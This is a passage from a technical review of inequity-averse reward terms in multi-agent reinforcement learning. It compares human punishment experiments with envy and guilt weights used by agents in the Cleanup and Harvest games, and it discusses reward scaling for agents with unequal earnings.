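Players mostly targeted the rich. Among the poorer two players in each group, 81 percent burned the richest of the others at least as much as the second richest, and the second richest at least as much as the third. The source of the money also mattered. The unfavored players burned much more of the money that others had received as an unearned advantage than of the money they had won by betting. The favored players did the reverse, which Zizzo and Oswald attributed to reciprocity, since these players expected to be burned and wanted to retaliate. The Fehr–Schmidt utility does not depend on the source of a payoff, so it predicts neither pattern.

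### Random incomes

Dawes, Fowler and colleagues (2007), in *Egalitarian motives in humans*, had a computer assign all incomes at random, so nobody had done anything to deserve a higher income. They put 120 students into groups of four, showed each student the four incomes, and let them buy tokens. Each token cost the buyer 1 and either took 3 from another player (a negative token) or gave another player 3 (a positive token). The groups changed after each of five rounds, and no two people met twice, so there was no cooperation to enforce and nobody to take revenge on.

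Over the five rounds, 68 percent of the students reduced someone's income at least once. Players who received at least 10 more than their group's average lost an average of 8.9 to negative tokens, while those at least 10 below the average lost 1.6. The number of negative tokens a player received in one round had no detectable effect on how many they sent in the next. Many players said they would feel annoyed or angry at a top earner who had only been lucky, and those players spent 26 percent more on reducing high incomes.

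Slightly more participants raised someone else's income at least once (74 percent) than lowered it, and they mostly gave to players below the average. Participants who wanted less inequality could lower high incomes or raise low ones, and they did both. This can't be observed in an experiment that only allows destruction, or in a game where agents can change each other's payoffs only with a fining beam.

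The results are clear evidence that people pay to reduce inequality, but they fit the Fehr–Schmidt formula less well than they first appear to. The lowest earner in each group spent nearly twice as much on negative tokens as the highest. Yet when the lowest earner pays 1 to take 3 from the top earner, the gap between them shrinks by 2 and the gaps to the other two players each grow by 1. The total envy penalty stays the same and the player is 1 poorer, so no value of α makes this worthwhile. These players seem to have cared about inequality in the group as a whole, which the formula does not measure.

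### Closing a gap or retaliating

People who pay to punish a defector in ordinary cooperation games could usually be retaliating for the defection or trying to reduce inequality, because defectors also earn more. Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2005), in *Driving Forces Behind Informal Sanctions*, separated these motives by varying how much each token spent on punishment took from a defector. Groups of three played a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma in which a lone defector earned 44 and each of the two cooperators earned 24. Each player then decided whether to pay to reduce the others' payoffs. One token took 2.5 from a defector in one version but only 1 in the other, where punishment therefore could not narrow the gap between the punisher and the defector.

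An inequity-averse player never pays a price of 1, however high their α. Yet 59.6 percent of the cooperators punished defectors at that price, compared with 68.5 percent at the lower price. Those who punished took about 8 tokens from the defector in both versions, so they spent about two and a half times as much at the higher price. Falk and colleagues concluded that the main motive was retaliation, a desire to harm someone who had acted unfairly.

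Defectors, by contrast, punished both kinds of player at the lower price: 40 percent punished other defectors and 34 percent punished cooperators, and neither looks like fairness. When punishment could no longer improve their position relative to the target, only one of the 46 defectors punished anyone. They apparently wanted to increase their lead, which means a negative β in the formula. Fehr and Schmidt left out this case because they expected it to have almost no effect on the outcomes they were explaining.

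Dawes and colleagues objected that punishment at a price of 1 can still reduce inequality in the group. They are partly right. If a cooperator pays 1 to take 1 from a lone defector, payoffs of 24, 24 and 44 become 23, 24 and 43, and their standard deviation falls slightly, from 9.4 to 9.2. But the sum of the pairwise differences stays at 40. When a single cooperator faces two defectors, with payoffs of 12, 32 and 32, punishing one of them makes the group more unequal by either measure. The objection also doesn't help the Fehr–Schmidt utility explain this punishment, because that utility counts only the gaps between the punisher's payoff and each other player's. Such a small and unreliable effect on the spread of payoffs is a weak explanation for the behavior of 60 percent of cooperators.

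A much larger study, *Individual differences in motives for costly punishment* (Claessens, Atkinson and Raihani, 2026), supports the opposite conclusion. In it, 2,010 people from representative samples in Britain and the United States played six short games. In each game another player, or in one case a computer, might steal £0.20, and the participant could then pay to reduce the other player's payoff. The games differed in whether the theft left the thief ahead, whether the victim was the participant or a third person, and whether a payment of £0.10 removed £0.30 or £0.10. Each motive for punishment predicts a different pattern of choices across the six games.

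Forty-three percent of participants never punished anyone, which was the most common pattern. Another 13 percent punished only when it removed their own disadvantage or made payoffs more equal overall. Only 2.5 percent exactly matched one of the patterns the study defined for revenge, deterrence or enforcing a norm. About 41 percent fitted none of the predicted patterns, and some of these punished thieves in every game, which looks more like retaliation than leveling.

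This design has a weakness, though, because participants were never behind someone who had not stolen. A person who punishes only thefts that leave them worse off than the thief would be counted as trying to close the gap, even if they would never reduce the income of someone who was simply richer. Marczyk (2017), in *Human punishment is not primarily motivated by inequality*, tested the missing case with participants recruited online. They did not reliably punish another player for creating inequality when nobody had lost anything. Punishment depended mainly on whether someone had suffered a loss, and only secondarily on inequality.

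The random-income experiment shows that some people will level down without provocation, and the experiment by Falk and colleagues shows that many will punish even when leveling is impossible. Neither a desire to level incomes nor a desire to retaliate can explain both results. Retaliation probably explains more of the punishment in games where people can wrong each other, because the envy weight α is much lower in experiments where nobody else acts. An envy term in an agent's reward reproduces only the leveling. An agent trained with it has the same immediate incentive to fine a neighbor that stumbled on a full patch of apples as to fine one that stripped a patch bare, if the two neighbors' smoothed rewards are equal.

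### Which values a designer can use

Human data support an α (envy) of roughly 0.1 to 0.6 and a β (guilt) of about 0.1 to 0.3, depending on the kind of experiment. The lower end for α is the better guide to how much people mind being behind in itself. Hughes and colleagues used an α of 5, which is above this range, and a β of 0.05, which is below it. Their α exceeds the highest estimate in the meta-analysis, 4.5, and their weights make envy a hundred times as strong as guilt, compared with 1.4 times in the weighted human averages. A designer may still have good reasons to choose such weights, but can't justify them as typical of people.

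The ratio affects how far ahead a target must be before firing the fining beam raises the shooter's inequity-averse reward. With five agents, three of them level with the shooter, the target must be more than 4.25 ahead under α = 5 and β = 0.05. Under the average human weights of 0.467 and 0.331, it must be about 27 ahead, mostly because the higher β penalizes the shooter more for leaving the target far behind. The beam's price does little by itself to prevent firing. It is 0.02 per unit destroyed, the lowest price that Zizzo and Oswald tried, and Claessens and colleagues report that 72 percent of the people who never punished would have reduced someone's bonus if it had been free.

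These values describe how a person making a single decision compares final payoffs, so a designer can't use them unchanged in a reward that applies the penalties at every step. With γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.95, each weight is effectively multiplied by about 14.5. A β of 0.331 would then act like 4.8, and an agent in the lead would get a much higher return from leaving an apple than from eating it. To approximate the average person's trade-offs, the designer would have to divide both weights by 14.5, which gives an α of about 0.03 and a β of about 0.02. This correction works only while the agents' ranking stays the same and the episode has many steps left.

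Most of these experiments prevented people from meeting again, so that nobody could profit later from having punished someone. Agents in Harvest do meet again, so they can learn to fine greedy neighbors to get more apples later. An α taken from ultimatum or public-good games already includes people's readiness to retaliate, so using it as an envy weight gives agents a second incentive to fine, in addition to the one they can learn.

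## Setting the envy and guilt weights: results from Cleanup and Harvest

Human experiments don't justify an α (envy weight) of 5 or a β (guilt weight) of 0.05, so the case for these values rests on how agents behave after training. Hughes and colleagues found that guilt got agents to clean the river in Cleanup, while envy kept them from stripping the apples in Harvest. Later work has partly confirmed the result for guilt, at least in small groups. The result for envy involved heavy fines, and the reruns described below did not reproduce it.

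### The original set-up

Hughes and colleagues trained groups of five agents with A3C (asynchronous advantage actor-critic), a standard learning algorithm at the time. Each agent used its own neural network to choose actions and estimate its future reward, and learned from 24 copies of the game running in parallel. At every step, each agent could see the smoothed rewards of all five. For comparison, they also trained selfish agents with the same algorithm but without either penalty. These agents failed to find a good outcome in either game.

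In the sweep, α = 5 and β = 0.05 performed best, but Hughes and colleagues present Cleanup and Harvest results for agents with only one of the two penalties. The values therefore look more like two separate settings than a tested pair.

The original paper shows returns only as curves, but *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Jaques et al., 2018), which Hughes co-authored, gives final figures for the same method. In Cleanup, inequity-averse agents reached a collective return of 275, compared with 89 for selfish agents. In Harvest, they reached 750, compared with 485. Jaques and colleagues don't say which penalty produced each result, but presumably it was guilt in Cleanup and envy in Harvest, since those penalties had worked in those games.

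### Guilt and envy in Cleanup

In groups of five guilt-averse agents, two agents cleaned steadily and removed large amounts of waste, which raised the collective return. Hughes and colleagues suggest that an agent that is ahead learns by trial and error that cleaning is the fastest way to reduce its guilt penalty, because cleaning makes apples grow for the others to eat.

The formula shows how much cleaning has to achieve for this to work. Suppose an agent that is ahead of all n − 1 others gives up one apple in order to clean, and the others eat G more apples between them as a result. The agent loses 1, but its guilt penalty falls by β for the apple it gave up and by βG/(n − 1) for the apples the others gained. Cleaning therefore pays when

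$$\beta > \frac{1}{1 + G/(n-1)}$$

With five agents and β = 0.05, G, the number of apples the others gain, would have to be more than 76. But if the penalties accumulate over time with γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.95, β is effectively 0.73, and the others need to gain only about 1.5 apples. Cleaning a dirty river can easily produce that gain, so a guilt weight of 0.05 is probably large enough, even though it looks negligible.

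Hughes and colleagues also offer a theoretical argument, which is less convincing. It covers only short-term payoffs, from the period when defectors earn more than cooperators and cooperation hasn't yet helped anyone. G is then 0, and guilt makes cooperation the better choice only if β is effectively above 1, where an agent would throw away its own apples to shrink its lead.

Hughes and colleagues also needed most of the group to be guilt-averse, because a selfish agent can eat while guilt-averse agents clean. The researchers describe guilt-averse agents as quite exploitable.

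Envy did nothing for cooperation in Cleanup. Hughes and colleagues point out that fining an agent for eating doesn't make cleaning any more attractive to it. The reward formula may create a further problem. An agent that cleans while the other four eat falls behind all of them. With α = 5, each apple it then eats raises its reward by 6, which gives it a strong reason to leave the river, and each apple another agent eats lowers its reward by 1.25. An envious cleaner is therefore penalized for providing apples to others, and it can level down without firing a beam by letting the river fill with waste.

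### Envy and fines in Harvest

The results were reversed in Harvest. Guilt brought only a small improvement, even when all five agents had it. Hughes and colleagues attribute this to guilt being a noisy signal of how sustainably an agent is harvesting, since whether the agent is ahead depends on exactly where the apples are, which changes quickly.

Envy brought a much larger improvement, and one envy-averse agent among four selfish ones was enough to produce it. That agent used its beam to fine agents that harvested too much. The selfish agents learned to avoid the beam, and the group left enough apples for the patches to regrow. A penalty for being behind can thus change the behavior of agents whose own rewards don't include that penalty.

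Hughes and colleagues plotted the number of apples eaten separately from the collective return, and the difference between the two is the reward lost to fines. They call the outcome "grossly inefficient" because fines used up huge amounts of the group's gains. If the figures from Jaques and colleagues are totals for an episode, inequity aversion added 265 to the collective return in Harvest. Each hit takes away 51, so about five more hits per episode would have canceled the gain.

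Surviving apples are also weak evidence that the group is better off. Jaques and colleagues found that Harvest sometimes produced very high collective returns because one agent had failed to learn and ate nothing, which left fewer agents to deplete the patches. They discarded those runs. An envy-averse agent that drives a neighbor away from the apples could have the same effect, and neither apple counts nor collective return would reveal it, so a designer choosing weights also needs to check each agent's return.

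### The delay test

Hughes and colleagues think inequity aversion works as an early warning, because the penalty arrives well before the damage. To test this, they trained agents whose guilt or envy penalty arrived late. Delayed guilt no longer raised the collective return in Cleanup, and delayed envy no longer increased the number of apples eaten in Harvest.

This is good evidence that the timing of the penalty matters, since agents didn't benefit merely from having a penalty in their reward. It doesn't show that fining did more good than harm, because the Harvest test counted apples and left out fines.

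The test also suggests that smoothing rewards over a long period is risky. With γ = 0.99, raising λ from 0.95 to 0.99 triples the time a past apple takes to lose half its weight, to about 34 steps. The penalty then depends more on agents' older actions, which is a milder form of the delay that removed the benefit. Hughes and colleagues didn't test this directly.

### Whether fines reach the right agents

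Envy protects the apples only if fines fall mainly on agents that over-harvest. Hughes and colleagues support this with a short model in which x of the N agents cooperate. In the short term, a defector earns d and a cooperator earns a smaller amount, c. The average payoff therefore exceeds a cooperator's payoff by (d − c)(1 − x/N). Envy lowers each cooperator's reward by E times this gap, and fines lower each defector's reward by F times this gap, where F is larger than E. Hughes and colleagues conclude that some agents will then cooperate.

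Subtracting one payoff from the other gives the exact condition. Cooperating is better when

$$(F - E)\left(1 - \frac{x}{N}\right) > 1$$

F must therefore exceed E by more than 1, which is stricter than the stated condition. Half the agents cooperate if the difference is 2, and 80 percent do if it is 5. The model never reaches full cooperation, because the gap that motivates fining shrinks as defectors become fewer.

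More importantly, the model assumes that defectors receive the fines. If cooperators received the same fines, defecting would still be better. Hughes and colleagues give two reasons to expect defectors to be fined, but neither holds in every group.

One explanation for why fines are directed at defectors is that agents that fine others avoid fining each other for fear of retaliation. This can't explain the most striking result, in which only one agent in five was envy-averse and so had no other such agent to avoid. It also doesn't help much when all five are envy-averse, since any of them might retaliate, including one that has been over-harvesting. Fear of retaliation can direct fines toward defectors only in a mixed group where the agents likely to retaliate are also the ones that cooperate.

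The other reason is that avoiding the beam may itself be cooperative. In Harvest, an agent that runs away from the beam stops eating, and the apples it leaves behind help the patch regrow. This works even if the agent firing doesn't know who over-harvested, because almost any agent that flees leaves apples behind. But it depends on the game, since running away from the apple field in Cleanup doesn't clean the river.

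Envy has some connection to over-harvesting, since an agent that eats quickly gets ahead. But the envy penalty depends on how fast an agent eats, and the damage depends on where it eats. A sustainable policy takes apples from dense patches and leaves the last few in sparse ones. Suppose γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.95, and an envy-averse agent has eaten nothing recently. A neighbor that eats an apple every four steps in a dense patch has a smoothed reward of about 4.2. A neighbor that eats one every ten steps, each the last in its patch, has a smoothed reward of about 1.7. If three bystanders are level with the envy-averse agent, firing is worthwhile once a neighbor leads by about 3.5, so the agent would shoot the harmless neighbor but not the one destroying the patches. An agent can also be ahead just because its apples are worth more, as in one version of Harvest that Demir and colleagues used.

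Tang, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games*, didn't test inequity aversion, but they show how much it can matter which actions agents punish. In their method, each agent trains a network to predict which of another agent's actions would hurt its own reward most, and it punishes the other agent for taking them. Without this network, the group's reward fell from 24.6 to 0.01 in the Coin Game and from 439 to 61 in a berry-picking game with 12 agents.

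Tang and colleagues also tested an earlier method that gives agents extra reward for punishing. In the Coin Game, both agents ended up punishing every action and never learned to collect coins. The envy term is safer in one respect, because it stops rewarding punishment once the target has fallen behind. But it has nothing like the prediction network to distinguish harmful actions from profitable ones.

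### What later reruns found

Several groups have since used inequity-averse agents as a baseline for their own methods. Total return in the table is the sum over all agents in one 1,000-step episode. The rows for Jaques and colleagues repeat the original results.

| Study | Game and group size | Total, selfish | Total, inequity-averse | Worst-off agent, selfish | Worst-off agent, inequity-averse |
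|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jaques and colleagues | Cleanup, 5 | 89 | 275 | – | – |
| Wei and colleagues | Cleanup, 2 | 120 | 140 | – | – |
| Mohamed and colleagues | Cleanup, 3 | 373 | 820 | 48 | 216 |
| Mohamed and colleagues | Cleanup, 5 | 248 | 964 | 5 | 96 |
| Mohamed and colleagues | Cleanup, 7 | 313 | 345 | 5 | 11 |
| Jaques and colleagues | Harvest, 5 | 485 | 750 | – | – |
| Wei and colleagues | Harvest, 2 | 490 | 430 | – | – |
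| Mohamed and colleagues | Harvest, 7 | 211 | −1,935 | 28 | −771 |

The studies used different maps, learning algorithms and training times, so only the comparison within each row is meaningful.

The best evidence for guilt comes from Mohamed and colleagues, who trained agents with PPO (proximal policy optimization), a newer algorithm than A3C. They chose the weights on separate trial runs, then trained each setting from scratch eight more times. In Cleanup with three or seven agents, the selected weights were α = 0 and β = 0.03. Envy did not help, and the guilt weight was close to the one Hughes and colleagues had chosen eight years earlier.

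With stronger guilt weights, the agents stopped eating, and in the trial runs they harvested nothing. The formula predicts this once the accumulated penalty makes an agent in the lead prefer to earn less, which happens at a β of about 0.07 when λ = 0.95. Mohamed and colleagues suggest that the comparison with cleaners makes this worse, because an agent that has just eaten looks far ahead of one that is cleaning, even though apples will soon grow for the cleaner.

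The guilt penalty didn't equalize earnings. The poorest of the five agents in Cleanup earned 96, about half the group's average of 193. In eight of the nine kinds of learner that Mohamed and colleagues compared, including the inequity-averse agents with access to true rewards, the two poorest agents did at least 71 percent of the cleaning. This is consistent with the formula, since a cleaner that earns less than everyone else avoids the guilt penalty but gets no other compensation. The penalty falls only on the agents that are eating, and a small β leaves them well ahead.

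The benefit also shrank in larger groups. With seven agents, the average total was only slightly above that of selfish agents, and results varied so much between runs that the difference means little.

In Harvest, the total of −1,935 that Mohamed and colleagues report is an average over eight very different runs. Its 95 percent interval is plus or minus 4,576, as it would be if seven runs ended near zero and one ended at about −15,500. The figures for the worst-off agent fit the same pattern. Each hit lowers the total by 51, so a total of −15,500 means roughly 300 hits per episode. This matches Mohamed and colleagues' description of agents that either almost stop harvesting or fire at one another.

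Envy may not fully explain the one disastrous run. Mohamed and colleagues also trained agents that had no envy term and were rewarded when they estimated that others were doing well. One such setting averaged −1,604 in Harvest, again with a very wide interval. With nine agents, nearly every learner with a social term collapsed. The seven quiet runs may be more informative about envy. Selfish agents earned a total of 211 in almost every run, while the inequity-averse agents earned next to nothing. They may have learned to leave the apples alone because eating puts an agent ahead and makes it a target, which would level everyone down without many fines.

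Training time may also matter. Mohamed and colleagues trained for 5 million steps, whereas Jaques and colleagues took up to 350 million steps just to phase in the extra reward in some of their experiments. The agents might have stopped fighting with longer training, but nobody has shown this.

Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, compared a new reward with inequity aversion in groups of two agents. They made Cleanup harder than the original by having the cleaning beam fail half the time. Inequity-averse agents earned slightly more than selfish ones and shared it more equally, but they spent about as much time cleaning, and both agents cleaned in only 2 of 10 runs. Wei and colleagues concluded that the agent doing less work had mainly learned to leave some apples for the other, which reduces guilt without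 adding to the supply. In Harvest, inequity-averse agents did slightly worse than selfish ones, although that comparison used a single random seed. The selfish agents already earned almost equal amounts there, so there was little inequality to penalize even as the patches ran out.

*Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment* (Kim and Sycara, 2025) tested groups of four agents, some of which started closer to the apples than others. In Cleanup, inequity-averse agents failed to learn the task, and their returns were about as unequal as those of selfish agents, with Gini coefficients of 0.536 and 0.522 respectively (0 means that everyone earns the same). In Harvest, inequity aversion produced the most equal returns of the seven methods, with a Gini coefficient of 0.087, but those returns were poor. A designer who judged the weights by equality alone would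 still have picked this method, because the Gini coefficient doesn't measure how much the agents earn overall.

### Comparing the weightings

The table separates what researchers have observed in trained agents from what follows from the formula.

| Weighting | Observed | Follows from the formula |
|---|---|---|
| Envy only | One agent in five can preserve the apples in Harvest, with heavy losses to fines. No benefit in Cleanup. | Destroying pays while the agent is behind, and there is no penalty for leaving the target far behind. |
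| Guilt only | Agents clean the river in Cleanup if β is small, and stop eating if it is large. Small benefit in Harvest. | Fining brings no immediate gain. Above a limit on β, an agent in the lead prefers to earn less. |
| Both, α larger | The strongest results in the sweep came from α = 5 and β = 0.05, but the published curves show each penalty separately. | With five agents, a shot pays at a lead of about four apples and leaves the target about 45 behind. |
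| Both, β larger | Seven agents shared the work and the apples in Cleanup with α = 0.003 and β = 0.1, using estimated rewards. | Being ahead by eating isn't enough to justify a shot, but retaliation can still pay. |

The evidence for a larger β comes from the study by Mohamed and colleagues, in which agents estimated each other's rewards from behavior. The seven agents earned 1,069 in total, and the poorest earned 116. The two poorest did 34 percent of the cleaning and received 24 percent of the apples, fairly close to the equal share of 29 percent. Inequity-averse agents with access to the true rewards earned only 345 in the same game. But those agents had different weights as well as different information, so the comparison doesn't show that the larger β caused the higher earnings.

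For Harvest, the formula gives a clearer reason to keep α below β. With five agents, α = 0.025, β = 0.05, γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.95, shooting a better-off agent is worthwhile only if its lead is at least 34. But even an agent that eats an apple at every step reaches a smoothed reward of only about 17, so no agent would have an immediate incentive to fire first.

An accidental hit could still start a fight, because it leaves the victim about 50 behind everyone else. Such accidents are likely early in training. Wei and colleagues saw negative returns at the start of every Cleanup run because untrained agents often fired the beam at random, although all of them soon learned to stop. If nobody earns anything new, the victim's disadvantage fades, so its immediate reason to fire back lasts only about 5 steps with α = 0.025, compared with about 43 steps with α = 5.

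Agents with so little envy, however, have no immediate reason to fine others for over-harvesting, and those fines preserved the apples in the original experiment. Mohamed and colleagues trained one group in Harvest with a weaker envy weight, using estimated rewards and a forecast of what each agent would earn next. The group kept harvesting and earned 271 in total, compared with 211 for selfish agents, but its poorest agent got 0.3 apples per episode instead of 28.

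## Comparing agents that differ in what they can earn

The weights discussed so far were chosen for interchangeable agents. Among such agents, a gap in smoothed rewards is at least weak evidence that someone is over-harvesting or leaving the cleaning to others. When some agents can earn more than others, the same gap can appear even if everyone cooperates. The envy term then gives a low earner a reason to attack an agent that has done nothing wrong.

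### Unequal earnings among cooperators

Demir and colleagues call a social dilemma asymmetric if the same outcome, such as mutual cooperation, pays agents differently. In one of their versions of Harvest, an apple is worth 1.5 to five of the ten agents and 0.5 to the other five. If all ten harvest sustainably and each eats one apple every five steps, smoothed rewards average about 2.75 for the high-reward agents and 0.92 for the low-reward agents, using the study's values of γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.9. A low-reward agent can't close this gap by cooperating better, because it would have to eat three times as fast, which could strip the patches.

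With the study's envy weight of α = 3, the penalty for this harmless gap is about 3 per step for each low-reward agent, roughly 30 times what the agent earns from apples.

The beam removes its target from the game for 25 steps, which can quickly shrink the gap. If the target's smoothed reward keeps decaying during that time, a high-reward agent falls to the level of the low-reward agents after about ten steps and has lost 94 percent of its smoothed reward by the time it returns.

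### Low-reward agents that stopped moving

Demir and colleagues trained each agent with deep Q-learning, in which an agent learns to predict the return from each action, and repeated every experiment ten times. Selfish agents depleted the apples in the unequal Harvest, and the low-reward agents fired more than the others even without an envy term.

When Demir and colleagues added inequity aversion, the low-reward agents stopped moving and the high-reward agents collected the remaining apples. They attribute this to the heavy penalty for being behind. This is a serious failure, but it isn't leveling down, because standing still leaves the better-off agents with more.

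Standing still isn't the best choice under the formula either. When a low-reward agent eats an apple, it gains 0.5 directly and about 0.83 more from reduced envy. A more likely explanation is that the agents failed to learn that eating benefits them. Most of the penalty depends on what five other agents are eating, so the effect of a single apple is hard to detect.

In the unequal version of Coins, one agent earns 1.5 per coin and the other 0.5. When an agent takes a coin of the other's color, the other loses 3 if it is the high-reward agent and 1 if it is the low-reward agent. Selfish agents took every coin and ended with an average return of about zero. Inequity-averse agents cooperated somewhat, but the high-reward agent cooperated less than the low-reward agent.

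The unequal penalties may explain this. A low-reward agent that is behind can narrow the gap by 0.5 if it takes its own coin, or by up to 3.5 if it takes the other's. One such theft can put the high-reward agent behind, which removes its guilt and gives it a reason to steal in return.

### The social-value-orientation reward

Demir and colleagues also tested a related reward, which McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, adapted from social psychology. Social value orientation (SVO) describes how someone wants payoffs to be divided between themselves and others. The reward expresses the current division as an angle and penalizes the agent for missing a target angle:

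$$\theta_i = \arctan\!\left(\frac{\bar{e}_{-i}}{e_i}\right), \qquad U_i = r_i - w\,\bigl|\theta^{\text{SVO}} - \theta_i\bigr|$$

Here $e_i$ is the agent's own smoothed reward, $\bar{e}_{-i}$ is the average of the others' smoothed rewards, and $w$ is the penalty weight. A target of 0° corresponds to a selfish agent, 45° to equal rewards, and 90° to all rewards going to the others. Demir and colleagues used 45°.

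An agent can also increase this reward by leveling down. If an agent has 4 and the other has 10, the angle is 68°, which is 23° from the target. The agent can remove the whole penalty by earning 6 more or by destroying 6 of the other's payoff. The angle depends only on the ratio of the payoffs, so payoffs of 4 and 4 meet the target as well as 10 and 10 do.

The incentive to destroy varies more than under the envy term, which gives the same α for every unit destroyed until the gap closes. When the other agent has 10, removing one unit moves the angle toward the target by 3.0° if the agent has 9, 2.2° if it has 4, and 0.6° if it has 1. An agent with 0 gains nothing by destroying, because its angle stays at 90° for any positive payoff the other agent has. However large w is, an agent with x facing another with y won't give up more than x/y of its own payoff per unit destroyed, because doing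 so wouldn't reduce the penalty. With payoffs of 4 and 10, this limit is 0.4.

Negative rewards make the angle misleading. Demir and colleagues point out that an agent with a reward of 10 when the others average −4 has the same angle as an agent with −10 when the others average 4. The formula also gives an angle of exactly 45°, and therefore no penalty, if everyone has −50. In a game with a 50-point fining beam, agents could meet the target by fining each other equally.

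McKee and colleagues found that an equal division of rewards is a poor indicator of how much a group earns. They trained populations of 30 agents and drew five at a time to play Cleanup and HarvestPatch, a version of Harvest with separate patches.

| Target angle, same for all agents | HarvestPatch, collective return | HarvestPatch, equality | Cleanup, collective return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 588 | 0.90 | −10 |
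| 45° | 666 | 0.97 | 1 |
| 90° | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 |

An equality score of 1 means that everyone earned the same. The 45° agents came close to this in HarvestPatch but earned less than half as much as the 90° agents. The comparison isn't entirely fair to the 45° agents, since McKee and colleagues chose w by testing only 90° agents. It also doesn't show that the 45° agents destroyed anything, because selfish agents earned even less and their earnings were nearly as equal.

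A designer should also check which reward a paper means by "SVO". Mohamed and colleagues use the name for a weighted sum of an agent's own smoothed reward and the others' average. If the angle is between 0° and 90°, this sum rises whenever others gain, so it never rewards leveling down.

### Shots at high-reward agents

With the 45° reward, the agents in the unequal Harvest earned more and spent less time out of the game than with inequity aversion. Low-reward agents kept playing, but Demir and colleagues concluded that these agents aimed their shots at high-reward agents, which is the kind of leveling down the formula predicts.

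Demir and colleagues infer that low-reward agents singled out high-reward agents, but the evidence is indirect. Both types fired equally often, yet high-reward agents spent more time out of the game. This could also have happened because high-reward agents hit each other or spent more time where beams were common. A count of who hit whom would show whether the inference is correct.

### Scaling rewards to each agent's own range

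Demir and colleagues propose judging each agent by how well it does relative to what it can earn. They illustrate the problem with two prisoners, one of whom has a previous conviction that adds five years to any sentence. In each cell of the table, the first number is the payoff of the prisoner without a record.

| | Prisoner with a record cooperates | Prisoner with a record defects |
|---|---|---|
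| Prisoner without a record cooperates | −1, −6 | −3, −5 |
| Prisoner without a record defects | 0, −8 | −2, −7 |

If both cooperate, the prisoner with a record is 5 years worse off and incurs an envy penalty of 5α. Defecting shortens that prisoner's own sentence by a year and narrows the gap to 2 years, which raises utility by 1 + 3α, so envy makes betrayal more attractive. Guilt has the opposite effect on the prisoner without a record, who prefers to cooperate whatever the other does if β is above 1/3. Comparing raw payoffs therefore leads one prisoner to cooperate and the other to exploit that cooperation.

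The remedy is to measure each payoff by its position between the lowest and highest that the prisoner can get. Both ranges are 3 years wide, so −1 and −6 each become 0.67:

| | Prisoner with a record cooperates | Prisoner with a record defects |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner without a record cooperates | 0.67, 0.67 | 0, 1 |
| Prisoner without a record defects | 1, 0 | 0.33, 0.33 |

Mutual cooperation no longer creates a gap, and a prisoner who exploits the other is now the one who is ahead.

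In a sequential game, Demir and colleagues apply the same scaling to smoothed rewards. If $m_i^t$ and $M_i^t$ are the lowest and highest smoothed rewards that agent i has had so far, its scaled reward is

$$s_i^t = \frac{e_i^t - m_i^t}{M_i^t - m_i^t}$$

The scaled values replace the raw ones in the envy and guilt terms or in the SVO angle. The agent's extrinsic reward is not scaled, so a given weight has a different effect. In the example, scaling shrinks a 3-year gap to 1, so β must exceed 1 instead of 1/3 before a prisoner will cooperate with a cooperator.

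A factor φ then multiplies each agent's social weights, so that agents with more influence over the environment have a stronger social motive. In Harvest, φ was 6 for high-reward agents and 4 for low-reward ones, and in Coins it was 12 and 4. Even the ordinary agents had factors of 4 in Harvest and 13.5 in Coins, so φ probably also makes up for the smaller gaps.

As a side effect, the multiplier raises envy along with guilt. In Harvest, it gives high-reward agents an α of 18 and low-reward agents an α of 12. A designer who wants advantaged agents to be more considerate could multiply β alone.

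Each agent keeps its own estimates of the other agents' scaled rewards. An agent that comes into view communicates its scaled reward directly. For an agent out of view, the observer copies the most recent estimate held by any agent it can see. Agents therefore don't need constant access to everyone's rewards, but they still have to report their own rewards truthfully.

With all three changes, both agents in Coins learned to take only their own coins. In Harvest, the low-reward agents became active again under inequity aversion, and all agents fired less. Under the SVO reward, high-reward agents no longer spent more time out of the game than low-reward ones.

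Demir and colleagues tested the changes together, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement came from scaling. In another version of Harvest, five agents had a wider beam but apples were worth the same to everyone. The full method helped there too, even though the two types of agent had similar reward ranges, so scaling could do little to correct the comparison between them.

The local estimates may themselves have discouraged firing. A target that is out of the game is also out of view, so its last reported reward may stay in the shooter's estimate until the target returns. In that case, firing does not immediately reduce the shooter's envy.

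### The incentive that scaling leaves in place

Scaling stops an agent from counting as better off merely because its apples are worth more. But an agent can still fall behind on the scaled measure through bad luck, slow learning or a poor starting position, and can still catch up by reducing another agent's reward. If a target's lowest smoothed reward is zero, removing it from the game for 25 steps cuts both its scaled and raw rewards by 94 percent.

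The price an agent will pay for destruction now depends on both ranges. For two agents with ranges $R_{\text{self}}$ and $R_{\text{other}}$, destroying one unit of the other's payoff at a cost of c is worthwhile when

$$c < \frac{\alpha/R_{\text{other}}}{1 + \alpha/R_{\text{self}}}$$

This example assumes ranges of 5 for a low-reward agent and 15 for a high-reward agent, and ignores the build-up of penalties over time. With raw payoffs and α = 3, either agent, when behind, would give up as much as 0.75 of its own payoff to destroy one unit of the other's. With scaling and the multiplied weights from Harvest, that limit falls to 0.24 for the low-reward agent but rises to 1.64 for the high-reward agent.

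The method protects advantaged agents from disadvantaged ones, but it can expose disadvantaged agents to an advantaged agent that falls behind. With raw payoffs the limit is always below 1, but on the scaled measure losing one unit counts as a larger loss for a low-reward agent than for a high-reward one.

The observed range can also understate what an agent could earn. If others keep driving an agent away from the apples, its highest smoothed reward stays low, and a small harvest then looks like a good one. The scaled comparison can't distinguish an agent with little ability from one that others kept from harvesting.

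Large fines cause the opposite error. Suppose an agent's smoothed reward has ranged from 0 to 15 and is now 5, so its scaled value is 0.33. A 50-point fine lowers the smoothed reward to about −45, which becomes the new bottom of its range. When the smoothed reward recovers to 5, its scaled value is 0.83. The victim looks much better off than before the attack and becomes a more attractive target. Demir and colleagues avoided this error because their beam takes no points, but the original Cleanup and Harvest beams would cause it.

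### Comparing with the group average

A designer could measure each agent against the group's average to try to reduce the noise in these comparisons. Economists have debated the same choice. In a model Bolton and Ockenfels proposed in 2000, people care about their own payoff and their share of the group's total, but not about how the rest is divided. Fehr and Schmidt (2006), in *The Economics of Fairness, Reciprocity and Altruism*, object that someone who only wants to get closer to the average doesn't care whom they punish, even if it's a cooperator.

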